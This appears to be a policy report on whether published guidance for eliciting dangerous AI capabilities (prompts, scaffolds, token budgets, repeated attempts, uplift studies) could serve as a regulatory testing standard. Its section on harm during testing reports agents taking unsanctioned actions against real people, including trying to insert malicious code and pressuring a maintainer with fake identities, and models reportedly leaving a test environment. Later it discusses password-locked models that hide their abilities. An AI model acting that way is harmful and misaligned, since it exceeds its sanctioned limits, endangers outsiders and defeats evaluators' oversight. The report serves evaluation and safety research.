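Those expert witnesses would probably agree on how to run the test. Most would say the company should tune its prompts on separate tasks, give the model a command line, read the records of failed runs and write down its settings. They would disagree about how many attempts the model should get and how long the company should work on the scaffold. The published guidance has the same weakness. Most of the method is the same across documents, but the targets for effort differ, and a regulator would need agreement on both to base a minimum testing standard on the guidance.

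### The shared method

METR, the UK institute and the international network all tell testers to tune on separate data and to look for failures caused by a poor set-up. METR and the UK institute also want the model to have suitable tools, and the UK institute and the network want a record of methods that did not work.

The network's ten members put much of this in writing in February 2026. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists eight areas of consensus. For example, testers should define their objective before they start, check transcripts even when resources are limited, and describe the elicitation behind each evaluation separately. The list doesn't specify how much effort testers should put into elicitation. The closest item is that they should estimate performance realistically, which may mean a model's best performance or its performance in expected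 use.

Companies and governments both attended the workshops in San Diego in December 2025 that produced the list. NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) calls the result a "preliminary consensus" that reflects many of CAISI's own efforts, including AI 800-2. The network's July guidance then built on AI 800-2 and referred readers to the UK and METR protocols. This borrowing helps a practice become established, but it means a regulator shouldn't count the documents as separate confirmations that the method works.

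The Frontier Model Forum was more cautious in its early brief on safety evaluations, which drew on interviews and workshops with its members' safety experts. It found "little scientific consensus" on how best to evaluate particular safety concerns, although practitioners had started to agree on some early practices.

### Three targets for effort

The AI Security Institute wants to evaluate models at the upper limit of their abilities. METR (2024) aims to measure the capabilities that a moderate amount of elicitation could reach. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science asks for a level of elicitation relevant to the purpose of the test.

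These targets could give very different results in the invented hacking test, where the model solves 8 of the 20 tasks with one attempt each and the company promised extra safeguards if it solved 10.

| Body | Target | Possible score, of 20 |
|---|---|---|
| UK AI Security Institute | The upper limit of the model's abilities | 16 or more, after a hundred attempts per task and further work on the scaffold |
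| METR | What moderate effort could reach | 8 if all the failures are real; 16 if those on the one-in-five tasks are spurious |
| International network | A level relevant to the purpose of the test | 8 for an amateur who tries once; 15 for a group that tries ten times |

The UK target is the most demanding, but nobody can prove that they have reached it.

METR's guidelines are less consistent about the target than the table suggests. They also say that testers should ideally do as much elicitation as possible. The closing declaration that another team is unlikely to improve the score significantly could require much more than moderate effort if that team had more money and a better scaffold.

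The network's target is the most flexible, and it may match the UK institute's when a test measures how much a model could help a well-funded attacker. The UK institute belongs to the network and is coordinating it in 2026, so it presumably sees no conflict between the two targets.

For dangerous capabilities, the bodies agree that testers should try to elicit much more than a plain prompt reveals. They disagree about how much more, and in the hacking test that difference determines whether the company has to add safeguards. The EU's Code of Practice adds a fourth target by requiring at least state-of-the-art methods that match the abilities of likely misusers. This resembles the network's approach, except that the company cannot choose a less demanding purpose for the test.

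### Do cheaper tests count as good practice?

In February the network asked what evaluators should prioritise, including in elicitation, when money, people and time are short. Its July guidance leaves that question open, along with whether lower-compute versions of evaluations count as good practice. A regulator setting a testing floor would have to decide whether they do, because the floor is the least demanding test it would accept.

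The answer should depend on how the tester saves the money. Suppose the company wants to halve the cost of the ten-attempt hacking test. It could run a random half of the tasks with ten attempts each, or all 20 tasks with five attempts each. Both options use the same number of attempts, but the expected scores differ:

| Version of the test | Total attempts | Expected success rate |
|---|---|---|
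| 20 tasks, ten attempts each | 200 | 75% |
| 10 random tasks, ten attempts each | 100 | 75% |
| 20 tasks, five attempts each | 100 | 64% |
| 20 tasks, two attempts each | 40 | 48% |

Using fewer tasks makes the result less precise, which a properly calculated margin of error would show. The usual margin of error would not show the effect of using fewer attempts per task, which lowers the expected score. With two attempts, the expected score falls just below the company's 50% threshold even though the model is the same. A regulator could therefore be fairly lenient about small samples, provided that the company reported the uncertainty, but should be much stricter about cuts in effort per task.

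Individual members of the network have started to answer the February questions. The AI Security Institute summarises a paper on priorities from INESIA, France's national institute for AI evaluation and security. INESIA advises testers to first work out which decision the test will inform and which results would change that decision. It then advises them to start with light testing, go deeper if they find a signal, and report the limitations.

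This is sensible advice for a small team. But the light test, like companies' partial benchmark runs, needs enough elicitation to detect a signal, and the network has not agreed on how much is enough.

*What information should AI evaluators share?*, a post by Canada's institute on the website of the Canadian industry ministry (ISED), recommends giving readers enough information to understand, trust and responsibly use the results. It makes an exception for sensitive material, such as datasets on chemical weapons or insights into bypassing safeguards. Singapore's institute wrote about testing whole AI systems, including the software around the model. These posts may influence the network's later guidance, but each is one member's view.

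### What NIST asked, and two of the answers

When NIST introduced AI 800-2, it observed that consistent evaluation practices "are only beginning to emerge". It asked which practices already existed and which were emerging, and the replies could have been the best available survey of consensus. But CAISI did not plan to publish them, although it warned that they might be subject to public disclosure. NIST (2026) was more open about comments on a separate draft evaluation framework, AI 200-2, telling contributors in August that it might release them.

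A British regulator therefore can't tell from NIST's announcement how many testers considered a given practice established. It can read only the comments that contributors chose to publish, and those contributors may not be typical. Two of the published comments show what else people want from an evaluation standard.

Researchers at Princeton University found, across 14 models and more than 500 benchmark runs, that the same AI agent often got different results when it repeated a task under identical conditions. Rewording an instruction without changing its meaning could also make an agent fail. They asked NIST to make repeated runs a basic requirement of testing, and they run each task five times in their own work. NIST's draft treats the number of runs mainly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty.

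Repeated runs would also improve elicitation, since a single run can easily miss an ability. But the Princeton researchers are mainly concerned with reliability, which means counting the tasks a model solves every time. Over ten attempts in the hacking test, the model solves about 15 tasks at least once but only 6 every time. A business that wanted to automate its security work would care about the 6, while a regulator worried about criminals would care about the 15. Two testers could therefore agree to run ten attempts and still report very different scores. The Princeton comment also does not say how much work on prompts or scaffolds is enough.

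The National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA), an American civil-rights organisation, and 17 other groups sent NIST a *Comment Letter on NIST Draft Guidance on Automated Benchmark Evaluations* (2026). In it, NFHA describes testing several language models for racial bias in recommending homes to buyers. It concluded that the most important decisions in an evaluation are what to measure and why. The groups want explicit tests for discrimination, and stricter standards for AI in areas such as housing, lending and criminal justice.

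The letter does not discuss elicitation effort, but NFHA's experience supports the shared practice of checking raw data by hand. When its staff did this, they found invented content and faulty prompt templates that automated scoring had missed. The letter also shows that agreement among technical testers would not satisfy everyone with an interest in the results. HSE's idea of good practice allows for these other groups, who may first ask whether the company tested for the right harm.

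### Do companies share an unwritten practice?

Good practice need not be written down. Frontier developers have tested for dangerous capabilities for several years, and they might have settled on a common level of effort without official guidance. The best public evidence of whether they have is in the reports they publish with new models, often called system cards or model cards.

McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues (2025) found no widely used standard at the time for documenting tests of dangerous capabilities. In *STREAM (ChemBio)*, they proposed one for benchmarks on chemical and biological risks, after consulting 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies. Under its elicitation criteria, a report should give the exact model version, the safeguards active during the test, and enough detail about the elicitation techniques. STREAM assesses how well a company reports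 a test, so a well-reported weak test could meet every criterion.

Reed, McCaslin and Righetti, who helped write STREAM, then used it to compare the spring 2025 reports on OpenAI's o3, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025). They chose these reports partly because they were among the most detailed available. For most tests, two of the researchers independently judged whether the report satisfied each criterion fully, partly or not at all. All three then met to settle disagreements and invited the companies' safety teams to object before they finalised the results.

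Together, the three reports fully or partly satisfied 16 of the 23 criteria, but each report generally satisfied far fewer for any single test. OpenAI's report satisfied 11 of 20 applicable criteria for one benchmark and 8 of 22 for another. Anthropic's report satisfied at most 11 of 23 for any test, and Google DeepMind's at most 5 of 19. No report gave full details of elicitation, included example questions, or specified which results would have changed the company's conclusions.

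The companies even used the same test differently. All three reported on versions of the Virology Capabilities Test, which asks models to solve problems in laboratory work. Google DeepMind gave confidence intervals but no scores for human experts, while the other two gave expert scores but no confidence intervals. OpenAI used an easier multiple-choice format, in which its o3 model and the older o1 both scored 59%. When the test's developer, SecureBio, later used its recommended format, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%. A company that compared a new model with an old one using the easier format could have missed that improvement.

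Reed and colleagues suggest that companies may have left out elicitation details because they did not think to include them, or because the details could help attackers or competitors. The companies might still have been using similar methods internally. But a regulator must be able to describe a practice before recognising it, and these reports do not give enough detail for that. Under STREAM, a company can show sensitive details to an independent body, which publicly confirms that the elicitation followed best practice, but that body would need to know what best practice was.

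The comparison covered only three reports and predates the models now on sale. Its authors also thought that reporting was becoming more detailed over time. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, June 2026), a much larger audit, gives little sign that the problem has gone away. It analysed about 102,000 public results covering 5,816 models and 635 benchmarks, and checked whether each result came with the basic settings needed to reproduce it, such as the prompt template and the token limit.

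At least one of these settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and scoring method. Where the researchers could pair a developer's report with an outsider's, the developers had supplied none of the settings being checked and the outsiders had supplied 16.6%. When several organisations reported the same measurement, their scores differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases.

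Differences in elicitation may explain many of those gaps, but nobody can tell without the settings. The audit covers AI benchmarks in general, and companies may document tests for biological weapons more carefully than tests of school mathematics. Reuel and colleagues took the results from a community repository, which may omit some settings given in the original reports. Even so, if the industry had an established practice on elicitation, there would probably be more public evidence of it.

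Companies' safety policies leave a similar gap. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) assessed whether developers had justified the claim that their elicitation matches the efforts of likely attackers. One developer scored 50%. Its policy named prompt engineering, fine-tuning and tools for agents, but did not connect them to anything an attacker would do. Testers in general can similarly name the same techniques but have not agreed on how far to take them.

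### A rival protocol

*PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, argues that there is no generally established protocol for AI evaluation beyond frontier developers' own practices. Two of its ten authors work at the EU's AI Office, which would have good reason to use such a protocol if one existed. The paper also criticises some of the largest developers for disclosing very little in recent system cards about why they chose their tests or whether they ran others that they did not report.

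Their answer is a protocol for evaluations of any kind of AI, with six phases:

1. Define the goals of the evaluation and the resources available.
2. Choose the methods and decide how to analyse the results.
3. Write a project plan and preregister it.
4. Run a pilot, then collect the full data.
5. Analyse the data and check the assumptions behind the analysis.
6. Draw conclusions, explain any departures from the plan and file a final report.

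Testers put the preregistered plan in a time-stamped repository, either publicly or with access for selected reviewers. They may change it later, but they must explain why. Carro and colleagues borrowed the protocol's structure from a 1990s data-mining standard and preregistration from sciences such as medicine and psychology. They expect the protocol to be particularly useful to small and medium-sized teams without an established way of running evaluations.

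PREP-Eval puts more weight on planning than METR's guidelines do, because its testers commit to as much as they can beforehand. This would help a regulator by making it harder for a company to run several versions of a test and report only the most reassuring one. The disadvantage is that a team doing thorough elicitation might have to file many amendments to its plan.

The protocol's outline of tasks does not set a minimum amount of elicitation. A company could register a plan for one attempt at each hacking task, follow it exactly and report solving 8 out of 20. Reviewers with access to the plan would see the weakness before the test began, but they would need some other standard to argue that one attempt was too few.

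The protocol also has little record of practical use. Five of its six example cases are existing studies to which it was fitted afterwards, and the sixth is invented. The examples help explain how to fill in the documents, but they cannot show whether preregistration would have changed what the testers did.

### Is agreement on method enough?

A regulator might not need testers to agree on how much effort is enough. How much risk to accept is a political decision, so the regulator could adopt the testers' method and set the number of attempts itself. The duty to make a "suitable and sufficient" risk assessment already lets the amount of work vary with the case. Requiring the same level of effort from every company could also be wasteful, since a model that helps students with chemistry needs less testing for hacking than one that runs agents on company networks.

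Inspectors could also enforce the shared method without deciding between ten attempts and fifty. They could reject a score if the company had tuned its prompts on the final tasks, or if nobody had read the failed runs. They could also require records of the settings, which would clearly improve on the reports that Reed and colleagues examined.

This argument is persuasive for rules on how to conduct and record tests. It is much weaker for a rule that sets a minimum level of testing effort, because the shared practices are better at preventing careless testing than testing with too little effort. Keeping tuning data separate prevents scores that are too high, and records help a reviewer find out what happened. Providing tools and searching for faulty set-ups do raise scores that are too low, but of the three bodies only METR gives testers a rule for when to stop searching, and that rule leaves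 them a lot of discretion.

The regulator could set its own number of attempts per task, but it would then be creating a new standard instead of recognising an existing one. HSE's criteria would require it to consider what the extra effort costs and what it achieves, and testers have not agreed on either. Until somebody sets the number, a company could follow every shared practice while making only one attempt per task, then release the model without extra safeguards. An inspector relying on the shared method alone would have no grounds to object.

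## Does the guidance stay valid as AI models change?

A regulator could close that gap by requiring ten attempts at each hacking task, with 200,000 tokens per attempt. Inspectors could easily enforce this rule, but it might not remain a serious test for long.

Some of the published advice is still valid. Testers will need separate data for tuning and records of settings and failed runs, whatever model they test. Advice that depends on what models could do at the time goes out of date much faster.

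| Instruction | Source | How it has aged |
|---|---|---|
| Tune on separate data | METR, UK institute, international network | Still sound |
| Record settings and methods that failed | UK institute, international network | Still sound |
| Allow computation worth at least twice the human labour cost | METR, 2024 | Still generous for hacking tasks |
| Provide written reasoning, a command line and a way to manage long tasks | METR, 2024 | Now a very low minimum |
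| Check the procedure on a reference model such as GPT-4 | METR, 2024 | Sound idea, outdated model |
| Allow 200,000 tokens per attempt | The invented rule above | Already far too low |

METR's reference-model check is still a good idea, though GPT-4 is now a dated choice of reference. If GPT-4 scores much worse than usual, the tester knows that something in the set-up is broken. But older models tended to lose track of long tasks, so a normal GPT-4 score doesn't show whether the scaffold would support a newer model through many hours of work. A tester could therefore pass the check and still badly underestimate a model from 2026.

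### Why a fixed budget becomes a weaker test

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) and the security company Irregular tested the effect of higher limits on tokens or steps in AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* (March 2026). Each tested frontier models, including several released in November 2025, on some of its private hacking tasks. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt, and Irregular allowed 1,000 agent steps (turns). Both also helped the models keep track of more history than would fit in their context windows.

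Larger token budgets raised success rates for older and newer models, but the newer ones gained more. They could make good use of 10 to 50 times the budgets testers typically allowed. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

Each doubling of the token budget added roughly the same number of percentage points to the success rate. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million, a gain of a little over 5 points for each of about 4.6 doublings. If a company had promised extra safeguards at 20%, the model would be below that threshold with 10 million tokens and above it with 20 million.

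AISI's runs cost about $10 on average at the 50-million-token limit, and all cost less than $60. At that average, ten attempts at each of the 20 invented hacking tasks would cost about $2,000. No frontier developer could call that grossly disproportionate. Costs would climb steeply beyond that limit, because each further gain of 5 points would require twice the tokens.

The study had too few runs to estimate success rates precisely, and it could not fully separate the effect of the scaffold from that of the model. It also covered only hacking. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, published in July, extended the work to other subjects. Raising the budget from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software engineering benchmarks by about 25%. On HealthBench, a medical benchmark, every model stopped improving within its usual budget. AISI thinks extra computation helps most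 where an agent can check its own work, for instance by running code. A single budget for every subject would therefore be too large for some and too small for others.

The July work also helps explain why a fixed token budget becomes less adequate as models improve. Agents need more tokens for tasks that take a skilled human longer: thousands for a one-minute task, millions for an hour-long task, and billions for a week's work. A cap therefore cuts off the longest tasks first. This hardly affects the results of a weak model, which would fail those tasks anyway, but it can understate what a strong model can do. AISI estimated that the best models could reliably complete hacking tasks that take a human about 2 hours with a cap of 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with a cap of 50 million.

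Extra attempts do not make up for a low token cap on each attempt. *Decomposing Smooth Agentic Inference Scaling* (Jorgensen, Mitchell and colleagues) distinguishes a longer single run from several parallel ones, and finds that the tokens needed to solve a given task fall within a fairly narrow range. In the invented hacking test, the model failed 4 of the 20 tasks on every attempt. If those tasks need a million tokens in one run, a thousand attempts of 200,000 tokens each would probably fail too. A rule on testing effort therefore has to specify the length of each attempt as well as the number of attempts.

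Researchers disagree about whether the gains from larger inference budgets ever stop. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios*, an AISI paper on seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026, found no plateau in two simulated attacks. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* found diminishing returns and an eventual plateau among models from every period it examined. But it found that the largest useful budget grows over time, so a fixed cap would become outdated even if gains plateau.

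UK AISI's figures suggest that a regulator would have to multiply a token cap by roughly 3.5 to 6 each year to keep up with new models. At a cap of 2.5 million tokens, the length of hacking task that the best models could complete had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024, or grown almost sixfold a year. The estimate for the cap combines that growth with the relationship AISI found between task length and tokens. AISI reports that leaving out any single model keeps the estimated doubling time between 4.1 and 5.0 months. The true increase needed could still be quite different, since newer models solve some tasks with fewer tokens and the trend may not last.

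METR's 2024 rule holds up much better here because it ties the budget to the cost of human labour. For a 14-hour task at £50 an hour, it would require a budget of at least £1,400, many times the cost of AISI's most expensive run in March. As tokens get cheaper, the same sum buys more of them. But the rule depends on an estimate of how long a human would take, which is difficult to make for tasks that few people have done.

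### The institute's hardest network

AISI's own tests have aged just as quickly. One, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a small, weakly defended company network and would take a human expert about 20 hours. In April 2026, AISI reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete it. Help Net Security's *AI cyber capability is speeding past earlier projections* reports that the model succeeded in 6 of 10 attempts in later testing.

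AISI then built harder simulated networks with advice from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre. The hardest, Zero Energy, had stronger security and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December, AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported that both OpenAI models had solved it in every completed run, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol had failed every time.

*GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the test network took five months to design, build and secure. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished. AISI's chief executive, Henry de Zoete, had expected the test "to hold for a lot longer".

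Zorz (2026) reports in *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* that GPT-6.2 Astra's median run took 15.4 hours, cost $168 and used 73.1 million tokens. The 50-million-token cap that seemed large in March would have stopped at least half of those runs before they succeeded.

The result does not show that these models could break into any well-defended company. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. The network had automated protection, but no people or AI systems were responding to the attack. Some Windows security features were off, and the software lacked updates from September 2026 onwards. The network was small, with no cloud services or real users, and the goal was narrow. A configuration error gave the models a better starting position than AISI intended.

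These caveats matter a great deal for estimating the danger to real companies, but less for judging how long a test stays useful. Zero Energy went from too hard for GPT-5.6 Sol to too easy for its successors, without giving a graded result for any model in between. If a code of practice had named The Last Ones as the required hacking test in April, a pass would have provided little information about the strongest models by December. The code would have needed a new test, although the specialists who built The Last Ones had expected it to last much longer.

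### When the test itself causes harm

Stronger models have also made some forms of thorough testing dangerous. In July 2026, AISI ran a hacking challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents in 10 of those runs took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of the actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took the other 2.

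In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI detected unusual data transfers on 28 July and contained the incident within about an hour. It found no evidence of harm, but said that in several cases only human vigilance had prevented harm.

AISI had deliberately given the agents internet access so that they could download tools and work under conditions like a real attacker's, so this was not an escape from a sandbox, the sealed-off environment in which testers run an agent. AISI had also disabled the developers' filters against misuse. Both choices were common in frontier testing and follow from trying to measure the upper limit of a model's abilities. AISI had judged the risk acceptable for earlier models and admits that it did not revisit that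 judgement quickly enough.

OpenAI's incident was closer to a true escape. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* refers to July reports that OpenAI models had left their testing environment and compromised Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI says Astra, which it had not yet released, was not involved.

Elicitation guidance now has to explain how to give a model enough freedom to show what it can do without letting it harm outsiders. The published documents do this poorly:

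- METR's elicitation guidelines recommend the best available tools, and list a sandbox that is accidentally too restrictive among the faults that testers should fix. That is good advice for avoiding low scores, but it pulls in the wrong direction on containment.
- NAAIMES (2026), the international network's best-practice document, leaves the design of sandboxes for agents to other documents, including AI 800-2 and METR's example protocol. The network does suggest cutting off the internet where a task doesn't need it, but as a precaution against cheating.
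- NIST's AI 800-1 recognises the problem only in its general warning against imitating a real attacker too closely.
- AISI has separate sandboxing guidelines, which recommend fitting the sandbox to the design of the test. A company that read only the institute's elicitation protocol could miss them.

Six of the seven documents predate the discovery of AISI's incident, and none of the six appears to have been revised since. The network's document predates it by only five days. The seventh, NIST's November draft, focuses on how much models help people rather than on agents acting by themselves.

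AISI is changing its own practice faster than the guidance is changing. It now requires testers to justify internet access, and it is adding finer network controls and monitoring that can block an agent during a test. It published an update on its security changes on 1 October, about nine weeks after the incident.

HSE's preference for controlling hazards at source was hard to apply to capability tests, but it suits this problem well. Blocking outside connections at the network is better than telling the agent to behave or relying on a stranger to notice malicious code. However, a real attacker would have internet access, so removing it may lower the score and understate what the agent could do in a real attack. A company that tightened its sandbox would need to record the change and consider how much ability it might have hidden.

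### Uplift studies have moving baselines

Uplift studies become outdated in two ways. The model changes, and so does what people can do without it.

For *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (2026), Paskov, Wei and colleagues interviewed 16 experts in July and August 2025 about 16 studies the experts had run or were running. Most of the studies were randomised trials, and the median number of participants was 110. Several of the difficulties the experts described arose because AI systems, users' skills and the basis for comparison were all changing quickly.

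In the earlier example, 5 of 50 volunteers completed a laboratory task without a model and 10 of 50 completed it with one, an uplift of 10 percentage points. Suppose the first group used an ordinary search engine. A year later, the search engine gives AI-written answers, and 8 of 50 succeed with it. The uplift falls to 4 percentage points, even though 10 of 50 still succeed with the model.

Either figure could be right, depending on the decision. The smaller one is a better estimate of what releasing one more model would add, while the larger one is a better guide to how much AI has increased the danger overall, because the newer search engine is itself part of that increase. Guidance that only recommends a comparison with "internet search" would give different results in different years, even if its wording stayed the same.

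If a company updates the model during a study, early and late volunteers receive different help, and the average result describes neither version. Of the nine challenges Paskov and colleagues identify, they class only this one as specific to language models, with little or no precedent in older trials. Their proposed remedies include fixed model versions, shared conventions for control groups, and steps to even out participants' experience with AI.

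Fixing the model version makes a study more reliable but doesn't keep it current. By the time the researchers finish, the company may be selling a stronger model to people who have become better at using it. Most of the experts interviewed worked in American universities or research institutes and only one worked at an AI company, so the interviews may have missed solutions that companies have found but not published.

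The experts' experience suggests that the final version of NIST's uplift draft should require each study to state what the control group could use and when.

### Has revision kept pace?

Continued improvement in AI models does not disqualify the guidance, because HSE's good practice changes too. HSE's advice to inspectors dates from 2001, and ONR still relies on most of its main ideas. A standard can last for decades if its principles are sound and its details are updated often enough. So far, new documents on elicitation have appeared regularly, but old ones have rarely been revised.

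| Date | Guidance | Developments in testing |
|---|---|---|
| March 2024 | METR publishes version 0.1 | GPT-4 is the suggested reference model |
| January 2025 | The U.S. AI Safety Institute issues a second draft of AI 800-1 | |
| April 2025 | The Frontier Model Forum publishes its "snapshot" | |
| July 2025 | AISI publishes its elicitation protocol | |
| January 2026 | NIST issues the first draft of AI 800-2 | |
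| February 2026 | The international network lists areas of consensus | |
| March 2026 | | AISI and Irregular find that typical budgets are too small |
| April 2026 | | A model completes The Last Ones for the first time |
| July 2026 | The network publishes fuller guidance | AISI's agents act against real people |
| August 2026 | NIST issues the first draft of AI 200-2 | |
| October 2026 | AISI describes new security measures and plans for best practice | |
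| November 2026 | NIST issues the first draft of SP 2400-801 | |
| December 2026 | | AISI reports that two models solved Zero Energy |

The clearest sign of upkeep is the network's move from a short list of agreed points in February to fuller guidance in July. The length of hacking tasks that models could complete had been doubling roughly every five months, about the same as the gap between those two publications. AI 800-1 has had a second draft but no final version. METR's guidelines are still at version 0.1 after more than two and a half years.

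NIST has been opening new drafts faster than it finishes old ones. It closed comments on AI 800-2 in March, then published a draft of *The TEVV-Athlon Framework for Evaluating AI Systems* (AI 200-2, 2026), a four-stage method for designing tests of almost any AI system. This draft adds to the earlier work but does not replace it. The uplift draft followed in November, with a 90-day comment period. If the hacking trend continued, the tasks that models could complete would become about 55% longer over those 90 days.

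A defender of the guidance could reasonably reply that new findings are published elsewhere. AISI has published its research on token budgets and now tests models at several budgets, including very large ones. A specialist who follows its posts would know that a cap of 2.5 million tokens is too low for a frontier model. Companies also need time to plan their tests, so revising every document after every finding would inconvenience them.

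That reply works for specialists, but an inspector needs to know which advice applied when a company ran its test. A company could truthfully say in December 2026 that it had followed the institute's published elicitation protocol, even if it used a budget that the institute's own researchers had shown to be inadequate nine months earlier. Its testing would be poor even though the protocol's advice on baselines and records was still good.

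AISI is working on "minimum informative budgets", which it would set by checking whether a model's results have stopped improving with more computation. Such a rule could stay valid much longer than a fixed number, because testers would apply it afresh to each model. But it would be expensive to apply where performance keeps rising, and AISI has not yet worked out how to predict the results of large runs from smaller ones. Until it does, a regulator that wanted a figure would have to choose one and keep changing it as part of keeping recognised guidance current.

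## Does following the guidance reveal what a model can do?

An up-to-date token budget is useful only if the rest of the procedure works. The last of the four tests, effect, is whether following the guidance brings out what a model can do. There is good evidence that elicitation can raise scores a lot, but very little evidence that a tester who follows one of the published documents will get those gains.

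### How much elicitation can add

The UK institute's statement that elicitation can improve a model as much as five to twenty times more training computation probably comes from Epoch AI's *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining*, which summarises a survey of ways to improve a model after training. The survey measures each technique by its "compute-equivalent gain". If a better prompt raises a model's score from 50% to 60%, and training with five times as much computation would have done the same, the prompt has a compute-equivalent gain of five.

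Epoch AI's headline range is 5 to 20, although the body of its summary gives 5 to 30 as typical. Both ranges come from published benchmark results for models that are now old, and researchers seldom publish a prompt that didn't help. The figures show that good techniques can matter as much as a much larger training run, but a regulator can't use them to work out how many points a tester would gain on a new test by following a checklist.

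METR measured some gains directly in the 2024 experiments behind its advice on safety margins. It gave its agents 195 tasks, such as writing programs, repairing servers and answering hard science questions. GPT-4 completed about 5% of them before OpenAI had trained it to follow instructions. The June 2023 version completed about 30%, a gain that METR put at 26 percentage points. METR then improved the prompts and tools, and added a second model that chose the best of eight possible actions at each step. This raised the score to 38%, but the extra 8 points were not statistically significant.

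Most of the improvement therefore came from the developer's own training. METR tentatively concluded that a competently trained agent is hard to improve dramatically, though METR still expected substantial room for improvement.

Some later results are less reassuring. *Evaluating AI cyber capabilities with crowdsourced elicitation* (Petrov and Volkov, 2025) describes a set of hacking tasks on which researchers had reported a success rate of up to 40% for GPT-4o. Another team reached 92% with the same model after five weeks' work. Petrov and Volkov chose this case to show how badly testers can underestimate a model, so it is probably not typical.

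Petrov and Volkov also ran a contest in which teams' AI agents attempted 20 hacking challenges. They had picked the challenges expecting AI to solve about half, but four of the seven agents solved 19. One of those four teams had spent 17 hours designing its agent and another about 500, so a regulator that measured elicitation by hours worked would have rated two equally successful efforts very differently.

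A second contest showed that a set-up's good results may not carry over to different tasks. Most of its challenges required the agent to connect to another machine. The 500-hour agent solved 20 of the 62 challenges. Another agent, which had solved 19 in the first contest, solved only 5 because its software was not designed for such connections.

The scaffold still matters for newer models. In *Scaffold Effects on GAIA*, Starace (2026) tested five recent models with the same three scaffolds on a benchmark of general office and research tasks. On the harder tasks, Claude Opus 4.7's score varied by 28 percentage points across scaffolds when runs affected by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when those runs were counted as failures. GPT-5.5's score varied by only 6 points. The results did not support Starace's prediction that stronger models would depend less on their scaffolds.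 One scaffold had different tools from the other two, which may explain part of the gaps.

METR (2026) found much less to gain from replacing its own general-purpose scaffolds with Claude Code and Codex, which Anthropic and OpenAI had built for their own models. Neither scaffold made a statistically significant difference to the length of tasks the models could complete, and quadrupling the token budget in one case barely changed the result.

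These findings are compatible. Replacing one competent scaffold with another may raise a score very little, while a scaffold that suits a model badly can hide a lot of what the model can do. A tester with one score from one scaffold cannot tell which situation applies, so METR's advice to try several versions and use the best seems sound. A regulator should not require everyone to use the same scaffold, because the best one in Starace's study varied with the model and the difficulty of the task.

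### What a failed test proves

A genuine success proves that a model has an ability, but a failure doesn't prove that it lacks the ability. The scaffold may have been poor. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen et al., 2026) points out that the model may also have run out of tokens.

More attempts remove only some of this doubt. If a model fails a task ten times in a row, a tester can be 95% confident that its success rate is below about 26%. After a hundred failures in a row, the limit falls to about 3%. But both limits apply only to the set-up the tester used, not to a scaffold that nobody has built yet.

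To interpret a failure properly, a tester needs to know how often the procedure finds an ability that really exists. Suppose experts think there is a 50% chance that a model can carry out a particular attack. The tester runs the full procedure and the model fails. The remaining chance that it has the ability depends heavily on the procedure:

| How often the procedure finds a real ability | Chance that the model has the ability, after a failed test |
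|---|---|
| 95% | 5% |
| 80% | 17% |
| 40% | 38% |

A company would report the same failed test in all three cases, though it would be strong evidence that the model is safe to release in the first and would hardly change the experts' minds in the last. Neither METR nor the UK institute appears to have published a detection rate for its procedure.

Redwood Research's *When does capability elicitation bound risk?* describes another way to draw conclusions from failed elicitation. A developer uses testers who are at least as capable as the people it is worried about. If skilled testers with more money and better tools than a criminal gang can't get useful help from a model, the gang probably can't either.

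This argument is strongest when conditions stay the same after the test. Redwood Research warns that training methods and scaffolds might later improve radically. A developer can hire better hackers than today's criminals, but they can't test the model with software that doesn't exist yet. The problem is worst for models with public weights, because the developer can't withdraw them when somebody finds a better method.

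### Testing the testers

Researchers can measure how well elicitation works by trying it on password-locked models, the optional check that METR suggested. The password reveals the model's hidden ability, so they know what score a successful method should reach.

*The Elicitation Game*, presented at the machine-learning conference ICML in 2025, compared three ways of eliciting hidden abilities from models: prompting, which changes the model's instructions; activation steering, which changes the signals inside the model while it runs; and fine-tuning, which trains the model further. It tested them on standard password-locked models and on a new kind designed to resist elicitation more strongly.

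On multiple-choice questions, prompting recovered the hidden ability in both kinds of model, but steering did not. On code-writing tasks, only fine-tuning worked on the more resistant models. The results also suggested that combining techniques helps. The paper recommends fine-tuning wherever possible, which supports METR's decision to include fine-tuning in its minimum. The results also show why a method that works on multiple-choice questions needs a separate check on longer tasks.

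These artificial models are an imperfect substitute for a frontier model. Their abilities are hard to find because somebody hid them, whereas a frontier model's undiscovered ability may depend on a better tool, several days of computation or a strategy that nobody has tried. A method that removes a password lock is not necessarily good at finding such abilities. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Finke, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) argues that little can be learned about a method's strength from success on an easily unlocked model or from failure on a model that has actually lost the ability.

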